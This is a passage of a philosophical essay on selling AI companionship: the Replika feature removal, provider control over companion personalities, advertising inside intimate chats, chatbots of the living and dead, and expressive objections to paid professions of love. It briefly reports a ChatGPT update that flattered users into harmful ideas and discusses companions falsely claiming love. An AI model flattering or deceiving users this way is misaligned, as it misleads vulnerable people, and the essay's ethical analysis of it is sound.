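But buyers face a double bind too. If companies refuse Colin, he is alone at four in the morning, but if they can sell to him on any terms, he is at the mercy of a business that may profit from his isolation. The sensible equivalent of Radin's compromise is to let the company sell the conversation but restrict how it uses the influence this gives it over him. Her concern about billboards applies more directly, because an advertisement for an AI girlfriend who never argues reaches many people who will never subscribe and may affect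 what they expect of each other.

### Would paid companionship change friendship?

Almost everyone would agree that a world with unpaid friendship is better than one without it, so the domino theory depends on whether paid companionship would drive out unpaid friendship.

Studies of what economists call crowding out provide the best evidence that payment can displace other motives. Satz (2019), in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?*, describes six day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness doubled, and when the centres dropped the fine three months later, parents didn't go back to their old habits. A plausible explanation is that parents had once felt they shouldn't take advantage of the staff who had to wait for them, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy.

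The economist Bruno Frey found a similar effect when he studied whether people would accept a nuclear waste facility in their neighbourhood. Support fell when the offer included money. Satz suggests that people willing to do their civic duty may have seen the money as a bribe. She adds that crowding out isn't inevitable and that price incentives can also serve good ends.

Panitch is more sceptical. She points out that in Richard Titmuss's comparison of paid and unpaid blood donation, nobody knows what the paid donors did with the money. They may have spent it on a parent's rent. A father might sell a kidney to pay for his daughter's heart operation. Paid surrogates often say they find deep satisfaction in helping someone start a family, while also bargaining hard over the contract. People can evidently want payment and care about others at the same time.

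Even if crowding out is common, the studies don't show that AI companions would cause it. In Haifa and in Frey's study, money entered an existing relationship that had depended on other motives. The parents who paid the fine had earlier felt bad about being late, and they were dealing with the same teachers. Colin pays a software company, but no money passes between him and his brother. The domino theory requires the habit of paying for company in one place to change how Colin thinks about company elsewhere, and neither study tested for that.

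Colin might also neglect his brother for reasons unrelated to money. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who talked to a flattering AI became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, but the experiment varied the AI's manner, not its price. A free companion could have the same effect. This effect would be a reason to worry about flattery but wouldn't support a theory about commodification.

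Panitch observes that prostitution has existed for millennia without destroying what people value in sex with a partner, and that paid surrogacy hasn't led anyone to regard motherhood as a job like driving a bus. People have also long paid therapists and carers to listen to them, and they still have friends. However, prostitution has always been expensive, risky and, in most places, shameful, so most people have had little to do with it. This history therefore offers less reassurance about companion apps, which reach many people and cost twenty dollars a month or nothing. Many teenagers use one before they have had a serious relationship.

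The Haifa result suggests caution, because if paying for company changed how people treat their friends, abolishing the payment later might not change them back. Researchers could look for early signs by randomly giving some users free subscriptions while others paid, then asking both groups how they feel about doing a friend an inconvenient favour. If the paying users had begun to keep track of what they and their friends owed each other, the domino theory would have some support.

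For now, Radin's test gives a divided result. Unpaid friendship matters enormously, but there is little reason to think that paid companionship will destroy it. That doesn't justify declining to sell companionship, but it supports selling it in ways that don't encourage users to calculate what each exchange is worth. This is another reason to charge a flat fee. If Colin paid per message, he might wonder whether telling the story about his supervisor was worth another forty cents.

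### Paying to keep the same companion

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 shows what can happen when a company treats something personal as fungible. The feature came with a subscription that cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Characters that had flirted with their users for months began to answer sexual messages with "let's change the subject". Replika restored the feature on 24 March for people who had signed up before 1 February.

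*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) first surveyed 101 users about how much their AI companions mattered to them. They rated their relationship with their Replika above the one with a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below the one with a close relative. These ratings describe enthusiasts, because the participants came from Replika forums, where the most devoted users are likely to be, and they felt about as close to their colleagues as to brands they bought.

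A second survey is closer to Radin's distinction. The researchers asked 120 users to imagine permanently losing various things and to rate how much they would mourn each one and how disappointed they would be.

On average, participants rated how much they would mourn their Replika at 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They also expected to mourn it more than a favourite car or app, but the study found no clear difference in how disappointed they would be to lose Replika, the car or the app. This is roughly what one would expect if the companion was personal and the car and the app were fungible, since losing any of them would be a nuisance but another car would make up for the first. However, participants were only imagining these losses, and Replika's chief executive had helped to recruit the participants.

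De Freitas and colleagues studied the real loss caused by the update, using 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and about 60 positive and 141 negative ones afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one over the same weeks of the previous year. Sadness became the most common emotion in the posts, although its lead over anger and fear could have been due to chance. The change upset people in these forums for weeks, but the figures can't be used to estimate how many users were hurt, because software classified the posts and people who didn't mind the change had less reason to write one.

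*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises the company for making the change without notice. It argues that the company should have supported users during the transition and should not have altered a companion's personality without the user's consent. Posters quoted in *Technically Love* complained that their characters or chats on Replika and similar apps had disappeared, and that they didn't know why and couldn't reach anyone at the company to ask.

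#### Who answers for the change?

Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that a good complaints department would not fully solve the problem of companies changing how AI companions treat their users. Through features such as memory and personal attention, a companion leads its user to expect what people expect from a friend, including commitment and someone who will answer for hurting them. These expectations make sense between friends because no outsider controls how either of them behaves. Colin can ask his friend Maureen why she has turned cold, but asking his companion the same question is useless because the company made the decision and isn't part of the conversation.

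Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". He compares the provider with parents who employ a nanny. They can tell her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else. A provider can change an AI companion's temperament while keeping its name, face and chat history, so the user appears to be in the same relationship with a different character.

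Providers might reply that everyone knows companions are products and that the terms of service allow for changes. Lange answers with the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian courts Roxane with words Cyrano supplied. Even if Roxane had known about the arrangement, she couldn't have held Christian to promises that weren't his. A disclaimer also wouldn't help a financial adviser who had spent months encouraging a client to rely on her. Lange concludes that it is wrong for a company to design a companion that creates such expectations while the company keeps the power to defeat them, even if it never uses that power, unless some weightier reason justifies the design.

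That conclusion is too strong for users who treat the companion as fiction. Ruth may be fond of her character and still regard its promises as lines in a play. Lange accepts that a novelist doesn't wrong readers who become attached to a character, but he argues that companions differ because their engagement with users is sustained and two-way. That difference matters, but it doesn't mean that every user relies on the companion's promises. Similarly, a landlord's power over a tenant's home doesn't make it wrong to let flats, but it does create duties towards the tenant.

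Lange's objection is to the provider's control over the companion rather than to the price. If a charity ran Colin's companion for free, it could still rewrite the character, and Lange would object for the same reason. He exempts a companion that runs on the user's own machine under the user's control. Payment makes matters worse when the provider can use its control to raise the price.

#### What the provider may charge for

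A provider can reasonably charge a fee for running a companion, because each reply costs it money. It can also sell a better memory to people who want one from now on. The theory objects when the provider charges someone to keep what he already has. Suppose the provider raises its price from twenty dollars a month to sixty. A new customer can go elsewhere, but Colin, who has a year of conversations with his companion, would be paying the extra forty dollars largely to avoid losing them. The provider would be pricing something personal to him as if it were fungible.

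This supports rules on the sale and doesn't require the provider to decline anything else. If Colin moves his history to another app, the provider should include a description of the character in a form the new app can read, at no extra charge. If he misses a payment, the provider should store his companion for a reasonable period instead of deleting it. A different model will play the same character differently, and some users will feel that part of the companion has been lost. Portability would still weaken the provider's hold over them.

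Giving users notice matters as much as price. Lange proposes advance warning of changes to a companion's personality, a period in which users can opt out, and help switching to another service when one closes. Requiring each user's consent, as *Alignment Is Not Enough* suggests, would be impractical because a single objector could force a company to run an old model indefinitely.

The company also has to be able to act quickly when a model is doing harm. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that it validated harmful ideas, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Lange regards even such a reversal as another use of the same power. He may be right, but two months' notice of the reversal would have helped nobody. A better rule would require notice before ordinary changes and a prompt explanation after urgent ones.

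Replika's eventual compromise suggests that a company can withdraw a service without breaking existing bonds if it stops offering the service to new customers but lets established ones keep it. *AI Gossip* (2025) says that the company restored some erotic features for paying users. Payment was a poor way to decide who got them back, because free users had also reported that their companions' personalities changed. A company also cannot make this exception for children, so it would have to check users' ages before restoring anything.

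### Advertising inside intimate talk

Claire Boine, a researcher cited by Figueroa, downloaded Replika and set it to friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, the character told her it missed her and offered to send a selfie. A blurred, suggestive picture appeared, with an invitation to subscribe to see it clearly. Boine was concerned that the app had turned erotic without her asking, while Figueroa is more interested in how an app presented as a friend came to sell her a subscription.

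Figueroa argues that every kind of conversation comes with expectations about what the speaker is doing. People know that a shop assistant wants to sell them something, but they speak to a friend, or to software that presents itself as one, to be understood. He thinks a commercial message misleads people when it is delivered in the manner of a friend, even if all its claims about the product are true. He compares this to the cartoon camel that R.J. Reynolds used to advertise cigarettes, which disguised a sales pitch as children's entertainment. He therefore wants a firm separation between commercial and personal speech, so that users always know which they are dealing with.

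Radin's theory explains why the separation matters even when nobody is deceived. Suppose Colin tells his companion he hasn't slept properly since the divorce, and the character recommends a sleeping tablet with the word "sponsored" beside it. He knows somebody paid for the recommendation, but what he said about his divorce has still become a sales lead, which puts a price on something personal to him. If this happens often enough, he may begin to wonder what each confidence is worth to the company, and he will probably share fewer of them. The domino theory is more plausible here than it was for friendship in general, because the paid and unpaid remarks come from the same character in the same conversation, so one sponsored remark could make him doubt all the others.

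Friends recommend things all the time, and Colin may reasonably ask his companion which tablets are worth trying. The companion can answer as long as nobody has paid for the answer, so refusing to carry paid recommendations takes nothing useful away from Colin.

The better argument for advertising is that some people can't afford a subscription. This is another double bind, since a ban on advertising meant to protect poorer users might leave them without a companion. But a provider can show advertisements without having the character deliver them. Advertisements that appear between conversations, look like advertisements and aren't based on what the user has just confided would still fund a free version, although they might earn less.

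Figueroa grants that companion apps had not fully adopted conversational advertising when he wrote, though OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. His examples of what could follow include a chatbot modelled on a dead relative that steers the mourner towards products evoking the person. Because the practice isn't yet established, providers can give it up with little loss. The theory supports declining it altogether. Labelling the advertisements would deal with the deception, but the private conversation would still be for sale, and rules on price or portability don't address that.

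### Imitating a real person

A companion that imitates a real person copies some of the most personal things anyone has, such as a face, a voice and a way of talking. That person may never have used the app. Radin fears a world in which people are interchangeable and their qualities are goods that can be separated from them. A company that charges a monthly fee for a copy of someone's charm comes rather close to treating that person's qualities this way.

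#### The living

People can agree to be copied, but the extent of the copying matters. Figueroa describes test chatbots from Meta that used the identities of celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Paris Hilton but had invented personalities. Someone who lends her face to such a chatbot gives up less of herself than someone who lets a companion copy how she jokes and flirts.

If likeness were strictly market-inalienable, an actress could give a company permission to imitate her but couldn't accept a fee. The company would collect the subscriptions and she would get nothing. Panitch takes seriously a similar objection to bans on selling intimate labour, that refusing to pay women for it while other people profit is exploitation. So the actress should be able to charge, but she shouldn't be able to sell her right to withdraw permission. If she signs away her voice at 22, she can't know what it will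 be used to say to strangers when she is 40, or whether she would still agree to it. Her contract should run for a fixed period, state whether the character may be sexual, and let her end it early.

Radin's argument about coercion also applies here, for example to the xAI employees who had to sign over their faces and voices for Ani. A worker may be happy to help or afraid of losing her job, and her signature doesn't show which. A flat rule that employers may not demand rights to workers' faces and voices would protect them better than asking each one whether she felt free to refuse. Workers could still volunteer, as long as refusing didn't affect their jobs.

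The provider should decline to imitate a real person who hasn't agreed to it, even if the service is free. If a man uploads his former girlfriend's messages, for example, the provider could require a recorded statement of consent from her. He could get around this by describing her from memory and giving the character another name. But the provider can still refuse the cases it recognises, and it shouldn't offer a feature designed to imitate people without their consent.

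#### The dead

Figueroa describes the market for chatbots of the dead as small and unsettled, with scattered entrepreneurs and no reliable business model. He cites several press reports, including one about James Vlahos, who set out to make a chatbot of his dying father, and one about a man who made a chatbot of his fiancée after her death. Vlahos could ask his father what he wanted, but the second man had to guess what his fiancée would have wanted.

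Suppose that Helen's husband, in the last months of his life, records forty hours of conversation and says that she may have a chatbot made from it. This is a gift in Radin's sense, because Radin thinks that people who give away something personal give part of themselves, and that the gift belongs to the relationship between giver and recipient. Helen can pay a company to build and run the chatbot without spoiling the gift, just as she might pay a mason to carve a headstone. But the company shouldn't be able to cut off her access whenever a monthly payment fails. It would be better to charge a single fee and give her a copy that she can keep or move to another company. She should also be able to shut the chatbot down without it pleading to be kept running.

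Helen's husband gave his manner of speaking to her and to nobody else. If she, or her children after her death, could license him to the public as a charming older companion, something he gave within a marriage would become a product. His manner of speaking is therefore a good example of something a person may give but his heirs should not sell.

Heirs have an even weaker claim when the dead person left no instructions. A daughter who inherits her father's letters owns the paper and perhaps the copyright, but it doesn't follow that she may decide what a chatbot says in his voice, and her brother may hate the idea. The estates of dead film stars already license photographs and film clips, but these show things the stars really did. A chatbot makes them appear to say things they never said, possibly to someone who is paying for their affection. Figueroa notes that the legal scholar Edina Harbinja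 has argued for protecting privacy after death, and such chatbots strengthen her case.

Copying a dead husband seems less serious than copying a former girlfriend who is alive to find out, because the dead can't be hurt and the grieving person can be comforted. But living people care about what will happen to them after they die, which is why they write wills, and they would have less reason to confide in each other if any heir could sell the results. A drawback of requiring consent is that almost nobody who died before the 2020s could have left instructions about chatbots. A provider might accept good evidence of what the person would have wanted, such as a wish he had often expressed to his family.

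Without such evidence, the theory supports declining to sell the imitation, since no rule on price or notice can supply the missing consent. It gives much weaker grounds for objecting to a widow who gives her husband's letters to a model on her own computer. She may be unwise, and he might have disliked it, but this is closer to rereading the letters, and nobody is charging her to hear from him.

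## What it says to sell professions of love

A companion with an invented character doesn't imitate a real person, so nobody's consent is missing when it types "I love you" to Colin. Suppose the rest of the deal is fair too. He pays a flat twenty dollars a month, the character doesn't press him to keep chatting when he wants to go to bed, and he can take his history to another app. Some philosophers would still raise an "expressive objection", which holds that selling a thing is wrong because of the attitude the sale shows or because it values the thing in the wrong way. A provider can't answer this with a study showing that subscribers are happier, because the objection doesn't depend on anyone being worse off.

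### Walzer, Anderson and Sandel

The political theorist Michael Walzer starts from the meanings that a society's members share. Every society has what he calls blocked exchanges, which are things money may not buy. A reader's summary of his chapter on money, *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), lists human beings, political power, criminal justice and exemptions from jury duty among them. Applied to love, his argument runs:

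1. Members of a society share an understanding of each good, and that understanding settles how people may properly get it.
2. Love has its own rules, as public office and honour do, and on our understanding nobody gets it by paying.
3. So anyone who sells love brings money into a part of life where it doesn't belong.

Walzer says that "prostitution" and "bribery" are words for selling things that nobody should sell, "given certain understandings of their meaning". That qualification weakens the argument, because if twenty years of companion apps changed what people understood by love, he would have no ground for objecting to the apps. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that people should question the meanings of goods, not take them as settled. Even on today's understanding, most people would say that Colin has bought something other than love, in which case there is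 no sale of love to block.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues from freedom instead of custom. She defines freedom, according to Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets*, as access to a wide range of significant options for expressing different ways of valuing things. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People value things in different ways. They use a tool, respect a colleague and love a child.
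2. To be free, they need practices that let them express each kind of valuing.
3. Markets suit things that people merely use, while love belongs to relationships in which people give to each other because of who the other person is.
4. If the market takes over such gifts, people may lose the means to value them as gifts.
5. So a limit on the market can make people freer.

Anderson (1990), in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, counts sex among the goods whose sale is disputed. On her account, a seller serves whatever wants the buyer can pay for, and an unhappy buyer leaves. Friends, by contrast, argue and sometimes refuse each other things. Colin's companion fits her description of a market good rather well, since it would declare its love to anyone who chose the same settings. The fourth step is the doubtful one. Colin's subscription doesn't stop his friend Maureen from being fond of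 him without being paid, and to show that many subscriptions together would, Anderson needs the same evidence that Radin's domino theory lacks.

Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can’t Buy*, separates two objections that people often run together. One is about coercion. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family hasn't freely agreed, and a fairer society would remove the problem. The other is about corruption, and fairness doesn't remove it. Someone who thinks that prostitution degrades sex will object even to a wealthy prostitute who likes the work. For love, the corruption argument would be:

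1. Some goods call for a particular kind of regard, and love is one of them.
2. Buying and selling such a good treats it with a lower kind of regard.
3. That degrades the good, however free and equal the buyer and seller are.
4. So it is wrong to sell love.

If Sandel is right, selling professions of love to a contented millionaire would be as wrong as selling them to Colin. He adds that it may still be right for the law to permit a wrongful sale, because a ban has its own drawbacks.

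One of Sandel's later examples is a best man whose moving speech turns out to have been written by a paid speechwriter. According to *The Meaning of Money* (Brennan, 2015), Sandel suggests asking whether you would be uncomfortable telling the recipient that you had bought the thing. If so, it may be a corrupt version of the real one. AI companions do surprisingly well on this test, because Colin pays for the service himself and already knows that its professions of love are bought. But he would probably be uncomfortable if the character said "I love you" and then thanked him for renewing his subscription.

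### What the wince is about

Colin might wince because the words are false, because nobody cares about him in return, or because the company is treating love as a product. Only the last of these complaints is about the sale.

Whether the words mislead anyone depends on what the user believes. An actor who says "I love you" on stage isn't lying to the audience. Ruth treats her character's flirting as a performance too, so the complaint about falsehood doesn't apply to her. A provider can undermine this defence by advertising the character's affection as real, which theatres don't do. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) quotes Replika's maker offering a companion who "would love to see the world through your eyes". This is the company's description of its product, not a line in a story, and a customer may reasonably take it at face value.

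Knowing that the care isn't mutual doesn't make it mutual, but the user may not mind, just as readers don't mind that a novel's heroine is indifferent to them. Colin has what he wanted if that was a story or some conversation at four in the morning, but not if he wanted to matter to someone. In that case, he would be no better off if the app were free.

The comparison with fiction also weakens the complaint that selling professions of love treats love as a product. Romance novelists sell declarations of love, and their readers don't think they have bought love. If Ruth is paying for an interactive, flirtatious story, she hasn't bought love either.

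| Complaint | User half believes the words | User enjoys them as fiction | Free software on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words are false | Serious | Disappears | Depends on what the user believes |
| Nobody cares in return | Serious, because he feels that someone does | True, but may not matter to him | Unchanged |
| The sale treats love as a product | Plausible | Weak | Disappears |

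Colin falls somewhere between the two columns about belief. He knows he is typing to software, but at the end of a bad night he may respond as if someone loved him.

### Hired mourners

Brennan and Jaworski think all expressive objections fail. *Markets without Symbolic Limits* sorts them into three kinds. A critic may say that buying a thing shows you regard it as merely useful, that the sale signals disrespect regardless of what the buyer and seller think, or that money makes a close relationship more distant. Brennan and Jaworski reply to all three that the meaning of payment is a convention, and that conventions differ and change.

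Their evidence comes largely from anthropology and sociology. Among the Merina people of Madagascar, men are expected to give their wives cash after sex, and not doing so is disrespectful. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer found that Americans between the 1870s and the 1930s thought of money as an affectionate gift. Bethany Soule and Daniel Reeves, an American couple, both computer scientists, pay each other for household jobs and say they now feel satisfied at earning forty dollars instead of resentful about the dishes. In some countries, a widow may thank her son for hiring strangers to weep at his father's funeral.

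Brennan and Jaworski then argue that if a market does good and the only objection is to its meaning, people should change the meaning. People once thought life insurance showed a wish to profit from a death, and families are better off because that attitude changed. If a society can't or won't change the meaning, individuals may justifiably ignore it. On this view, if a paid "I love you" helps Colin through the night and harms nobody, the people who find it distasteful should change their attitude.

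Hired mourners are the closest parallel to an AI companion that professes love for money. They display a feeling for a fee, and the funeral doesn't suffer even though everybody knows they are paid. A society could presumably come to see a companion's declarations of love as a similar courtesy. But mourners perform for the other guests on the family's behalf, whereas the companion performs for the person who is paying. A son who hired strangers to tell him privately how much they missed his father would be doing something odder, and it would comfort him only to the extent that he could forget he had paid them.

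The Merina husbands and the two computer scientists already have relationships with the people they pay. Their cases are good evidence that payment needn't insult an existing love, but not that payment can create one, and no change of convention would make Colin's character love him. So the reply is a good answer to the idea that money is cold, but it doesn't answer the complaints about falsehood and mutual care. Brennan and Jaworski could accept this, since they offer the reply only for markets with nothing else wrong with them.

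### What the critics answered

Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, agrees that symbols are conventional and that a bad symbol alone is no reason to forbid a useful trade. But he thinks many expressive objections were never about symbols. If Layman's father bakes him a pie and Layman sees it as a gift, he will see a reason to say thank you. Thanking his father puts that attitude into practice without symbolising anything. A cruel joke about his mother is disrespectful in the same direct way, even in a culture that sees such jokes as a sign of strength. Buying a child might be wrong for this reason, because the buyer applies the rules for priced goods to a person.

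Layman doesn't say which sales show the wrong attitude, so we have to look at what the people involved in a companion subscription do. Colin isn't putting a price on anyone's love, but the provider may be doing something worse. If its staff test six wordings of "I love you" and keep whichever sells the most subscriptions, they are using a lonely man's wish for love to raise revenue, and no change in custom would make that respectful. The objection is to choosing the words this way, so a provider that doesn't do so can charge for the app without showing the same contempt.

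Sparks argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that buying a thing shows a preference for it over the alternatives, and that no convention can change this part of a purchase's meaning. Love and admiration are responses to reasons, and paying for admiration doesn't give anyone a reason to admire the buyer, so he can buy only an imitation of it. If he keeps buying the imitation when he could have the real thing, he shows that he prefers the imitation. Sparks asks readers to imagine offering someone their love and hearing that this person would rather pay for the imitation.

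Sparks's argument applies only if the bought version resembles the gift and tends to exclude it, and if the gift is available without prohibitive expense or effort. Colin's subscription hardly meets these conditions, since nobody is offering him love at four in the morning and the app doesn't prevent anyone from doing so. Sparks would reply that Colin could put the effort into improving his chances. That would be fair if he had given up meeting people because the app was easier, but it is harsh on a man who has just finished a night shift. The argument applies better to a husband who spends every evening with the app while his wife sits in the next room. Colin's subscription doesn't use up anyone's love, but a person who sells a vote no longer has it to give, which is why Sparks thinks the argument works best for votes.

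Sparks also applies the argument to whole societies. A man who tosses a bowling ball out of a fourth-floor window shows contempt for the people below even if he hits nobody. Similarly, Sparks thinks, a society that allows a trade likely to make intimacy scarcer shows too little regard for intimacy, even when a particular sale does no damage. The comparison assumes that the trade is dangerous, and nobody yet knows whether that is true of AI companions. But societies can show the attitude he describes. For example, a town council might close its befriending scheme and give the lonely residents app subscriptions, each with a character that says it loves them. Even if every resident were sensible to accept, the council would have shown that it placed little value on their company.

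Sparks's point about reasons also counts against reserving professions of love for subscribers. If the free character is merely fond of Colin and first says it loves him on the day he subscribes, then even in the fiction it loves him because he paid. A provider can avoid this by charging one fee for the app, so that whether anyone falls in love depends on the user and the story.

#### Smoke and fire

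Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of “Meaning”*, thinks people in these debates confuse two senses of "mean", which he takes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Smoke on the horizon can mean fire, because fire causes smoke. It can also mean war tomorrow, if people use smoke as a signal. People can agree to change the second kind of meaning, but nobody can change the first.

This leaves the critic with a dilemma. If selling love is evidence of something bad, as smoke is evidence of fire, the real objection is to the bad thing itself. If selling love means something bad by convention, Brennan and Jaworski can reply that people can change the convention. Jonker considers Sparks's argument the most resilient of those he discusses, but thinks it also fails. A purchase may be evidence of a regrettable preference, but then the preference is what is wrong.

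Jonker suggests that many of the critics' complaints are about a market's causes and effects. Rising sales of "I love you" might be evidence that more people have nobody who says it to them, or that companies have learned to profit from this. Either would be a reason for concern, even if everybody agreed that paid declarations were charming.

Rondel (2021), in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, argues that Brennan and Jaworski define markets too broadly. He distinguishes isolated sales of a good from a society letting the market manage that good, and says that critics of markets mostly object to the second. Paid declarations of love are still closer to isolated sales, at least in the United States, where few adults use AI for romantic chat.

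Jonker's dilemma is persuasive, and it makes the critics' task harder, because if they object to what a sale signals, they need evidence that the thing signaled exists. Layman's version of the objection survives, since an attitude that someone acts on isn't a signal, and Jonker allows that such attitudes can wrong people. Layman's objection counts against a provider that treats a user's longing as a sales tool, but not against every provider whose characters say "I love you".

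#### Satz's reason for looking elsewhere

Satz rejects social meaning as a test of what people may sell. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, she points out that people regard food as a basic need and still sell spaghetti. A paid carer can love the children she looks after, and a believer can buy a Bible without thinking that the price measures its worth. For Satz, one virtue of markets is that people can trade a thing even when they disagree about what it means. Ruth takes her character's words as play, Colin takes his as comfort, and the provider treats both as a source of revenue.

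Satz says in *Noxious Markets* that people who object to diamonds that fund civil wars aren't thinking about what diamonds mean socially. But she accepts that convention matters where it has come to symbolize people's equality, which her own test protects. Many Americans would dislike a market in places in a cinema queue, even if it didn't lengthen their own wait, because making everyone queue has become a symbol of equality. An app's "I love you" is different, because nobody's equal standing depends on hearing it.

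Satz makes an exception for a few goods, such as friendship, that a sale destroys. The exception doesn't cover an AI companion's professions of love, even though they seem similar to friendship, because a sale can't destroy a love that the software never had. Her argument is still more convincing for spaghetti, which is equally filling whatever the cook feels, than for declarations of love, which are worth hearing largely because of why somebody made them. That is a reason to care whether the words are sincere, even if nobody pays for them.

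### Can a copy corrupt the original?

A convincing imitation of love might do harm even if nobody has sold any real love. Whether AI companions offer real love or an imitation is part of a wider dispute over whether an AI can be a friend.

Lott and Hasselberger say that friends care about each other's good for its own sake, know and welcome this, and share some part of their lives. They accept the common point that software doesn't care about its user, but they argue that the user can't be a friend to the software either. Wanting what is good for something, for its own sake, makes sense only if it has a good of its own. A camel does, since eating cacti is good for it whatever people want from it. Lott and Hasselberger think chatbots are more like cars, for which an oil change is good only because people want them to run.

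Unlike cars, chatbots portray somebody. Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding with compassion. The software works well exactly when the character is miserable, so anyone who wants the best for Lamentbot has to decide whether they mean the software or the character. A user may sincerely hope the character cheers up, much as readers hope Anna Karenina will step back from the train.

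The roboticist Kate Darling defends affection that isn't returned equally, and compares our future with robots to our past with pets. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker proposes "e-friendship", a one-way affectionate regard for a particular machine. Lott and Hasselberger answer that a pet's life, unlike a machine's, can go well or badly for the pet. That seems a good reason not to call these attachments friendship, but it doesn't show that they are bad. The two philosophers also allow that people may engage with AI as they do with art or fictional characters.

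Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, argue that friends need good intentions but not feelings. In their example, Shelly and Sam both want their friend Charlie to succeed. Shelly is emotional and is overjoyed when he does. Sam is depressed and feels little, though he may have wanted it more. Sam's feelings are a poor guide to how good a friend he is. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, replies that a nurse or a teacher can intend someone's good, and have rewarding meetings with them, without being a friend. People also want a friend to have singled them out. Colin's companion hasn't singled him out, since the same model will profess love to any other subscriber who asks.

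Neither defence of AI friendship supports a companion that says "I love you". Darling and Jecker defend Colin's affection for the character, and a spaniel doesn't tell its owner that it loves him. Weijers and Munn allow for AI friends by dropping the requirement that a friend feel anything, so such a friend shouldn't claim to have feelings. Sam could be an excellent friend to Charlie while feeling nothing at his wedding, but he would be lying if he said he had wept with joy.

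"I love you" may sometimes express a commitment more than a feeling, as it can after forty years of marriage. A system that reliably served Colin's interests might then mean it, but only if its provider kept the commitment, and a company that may retire the model next spring cannot promise that.

Sparks thinks "corruption" was an unfortunate word for Sandel to choose, because it hides the fact that the gift and the bought version are often different goods. Forged banknotes damage real ones because shopkeepers can't tell them apart, but Colin can tell his companion from Maureen. Repetition might make words of love mean less, though Valentine's cards have been sold for generations without making the word "love" meaningless. Cards are slightly different, since somebody still has to choose and send one, while a companion's declaration has no sender.

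A greater worry is that companion chatbots could replace human relationships. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, whose views appear in Sventek's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* (2026), thinks these chatbots can't be ideal friends because they can't care about anyone, at least for now. She grants that they can be fun, give useful advice and help some people converse better with human friends. But she thinks a world in which they replaced human relationships would be a dystopia, however much fun they were. She worries most about young people, who learn little about friendship from a chatbot that flatters them and that they can switch off without consequences. Lott and Hasselberger also warn that tools sold as friends may weaken people's capacity for friendship.

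These are predictions, and nobody seems to have tested declarations of love separately from general warmth, though Ibrahim and colleagues tested how flattery affects people's social lives. For an adult who has heard "I love you" from both people and software, the software's declarations probably do little damage to the human ones. Thirteen-year-old Josie may hear it from software before she hears it from anyone her own age, and she would have no declaration from a peer to compare it with.

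### Three replies on a birthday

Suppose Colin gets in at four in the morning and types that it was his birthday, that nobody at work knew, and that he is glad to be home. The companion could reply in any of these ways:

- With a plain declaration: "I love you, Colin. I've been thinking about you all night."
- With a character's line, in a story about a lighthouse that Colin set up some weeks ago: "Marta puts down the lamp. 'I love you,' she says. 'I thought the whole harbour knew.'"
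- With warmth that makes no claim to feel: "Happy birthday, Colin. Fifty-three, and they gave you the night shift. What would you have done with the evening off?"

The plain declaration is open to the complaints about falsehood and mutual care. Nothing in an ordinary chat app thinks about a customer overnight, and Colin hears the claim when he is least able to keep in mind that it is false. Making the app free wouldn't answer either complaint. Charging for it adds a further wrong if the company chose the wording to increase renewals.

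The same sentence might be harmless if sent to Ruth, because she set up the flirtation and understands it as flirtation. A provider therefore can't judge the sentence by its wording alone and has to know what the user thinks is going on. It could ask once, when someone chooses a romantic character, and explain in the company's own voice that the character's feelings are part of a story. This would take Ruth a few seconds at sign-up, and the provider wouldn't need to repeat it during the role-play.

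Marta's line is much safer. Colin asked for the story and a character in it speaks the words, so selling them is about as objectionable as selling romance novels. After a year of nightly visits to the lighthouse, the story may feel less like fiction, and one evening he may ask in earnest whether any of it is real. Unlike a novel, a companion can answer him, and it should step out of the story to do so. If it stays in character to reassure him, Marta's line becomes a plain declaration of love.

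The expressive objection doesn't apply to the warm reply, in which the companion neither professes love nor claims to be a friend. Some phrases, such as "I'm glad you told me", are borderline because they claim a feeling. But so does "happy to help" in an email from a shop, and a companion that avoided all such phrases would sound stilted and be little more honest. The warm reply may also do Colin nearly as much good as a declaration of love. A question about his evening off can make him feel heard, and feeling heard helped explain the relief from loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues measured. They didn't compare warmth with professions of love, though, so some users may get a comfort from "I love you" that a friendly question can't give.

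## Sexual and violent role-play and social equality

Satz worries about trades that present one group of people as existing to serve another, not about whether a paid "I love you" degrades love. Her main example is prostitution. If she is right about prostitution, her objection might also apply to sexual role-play with software, even though nobody can hurt the software and the user may know that the role-play is fiction.

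### Why Satz objects to prostitution

Satz (2010), in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, describes three kinds of people who sell sex. A fourteen-year-old girl works the streets to pay for heroin, and her pimp decides whom she has sex with. A Park Avenue call girl chooses her clients and controls her earnings. A man sells sex to other men, part-time and without a pimp. The usual objections about desperation, youth and violence fit the girl far better than the two adults, and regulation could address those problems without banning adults from buying and selling sex.

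Satz also rejects the idea that sex is too close to the self to sell, since some people find ecstatic communion in it and others treat it as little more than a sport. She does not think that giving someone else control over one's body is always degrading, since professional athletes let employers decide what they eat and how long they sleep.

Her own objection concerns women's status, which she distinguishes from their income. People have low status when others stereotype them, push them around, shut them out of important roles or treat their sex as a mark of dishonour. Her argument runs roughly like this:

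1. Most prostitutes are women, and almost all of their clients are men.
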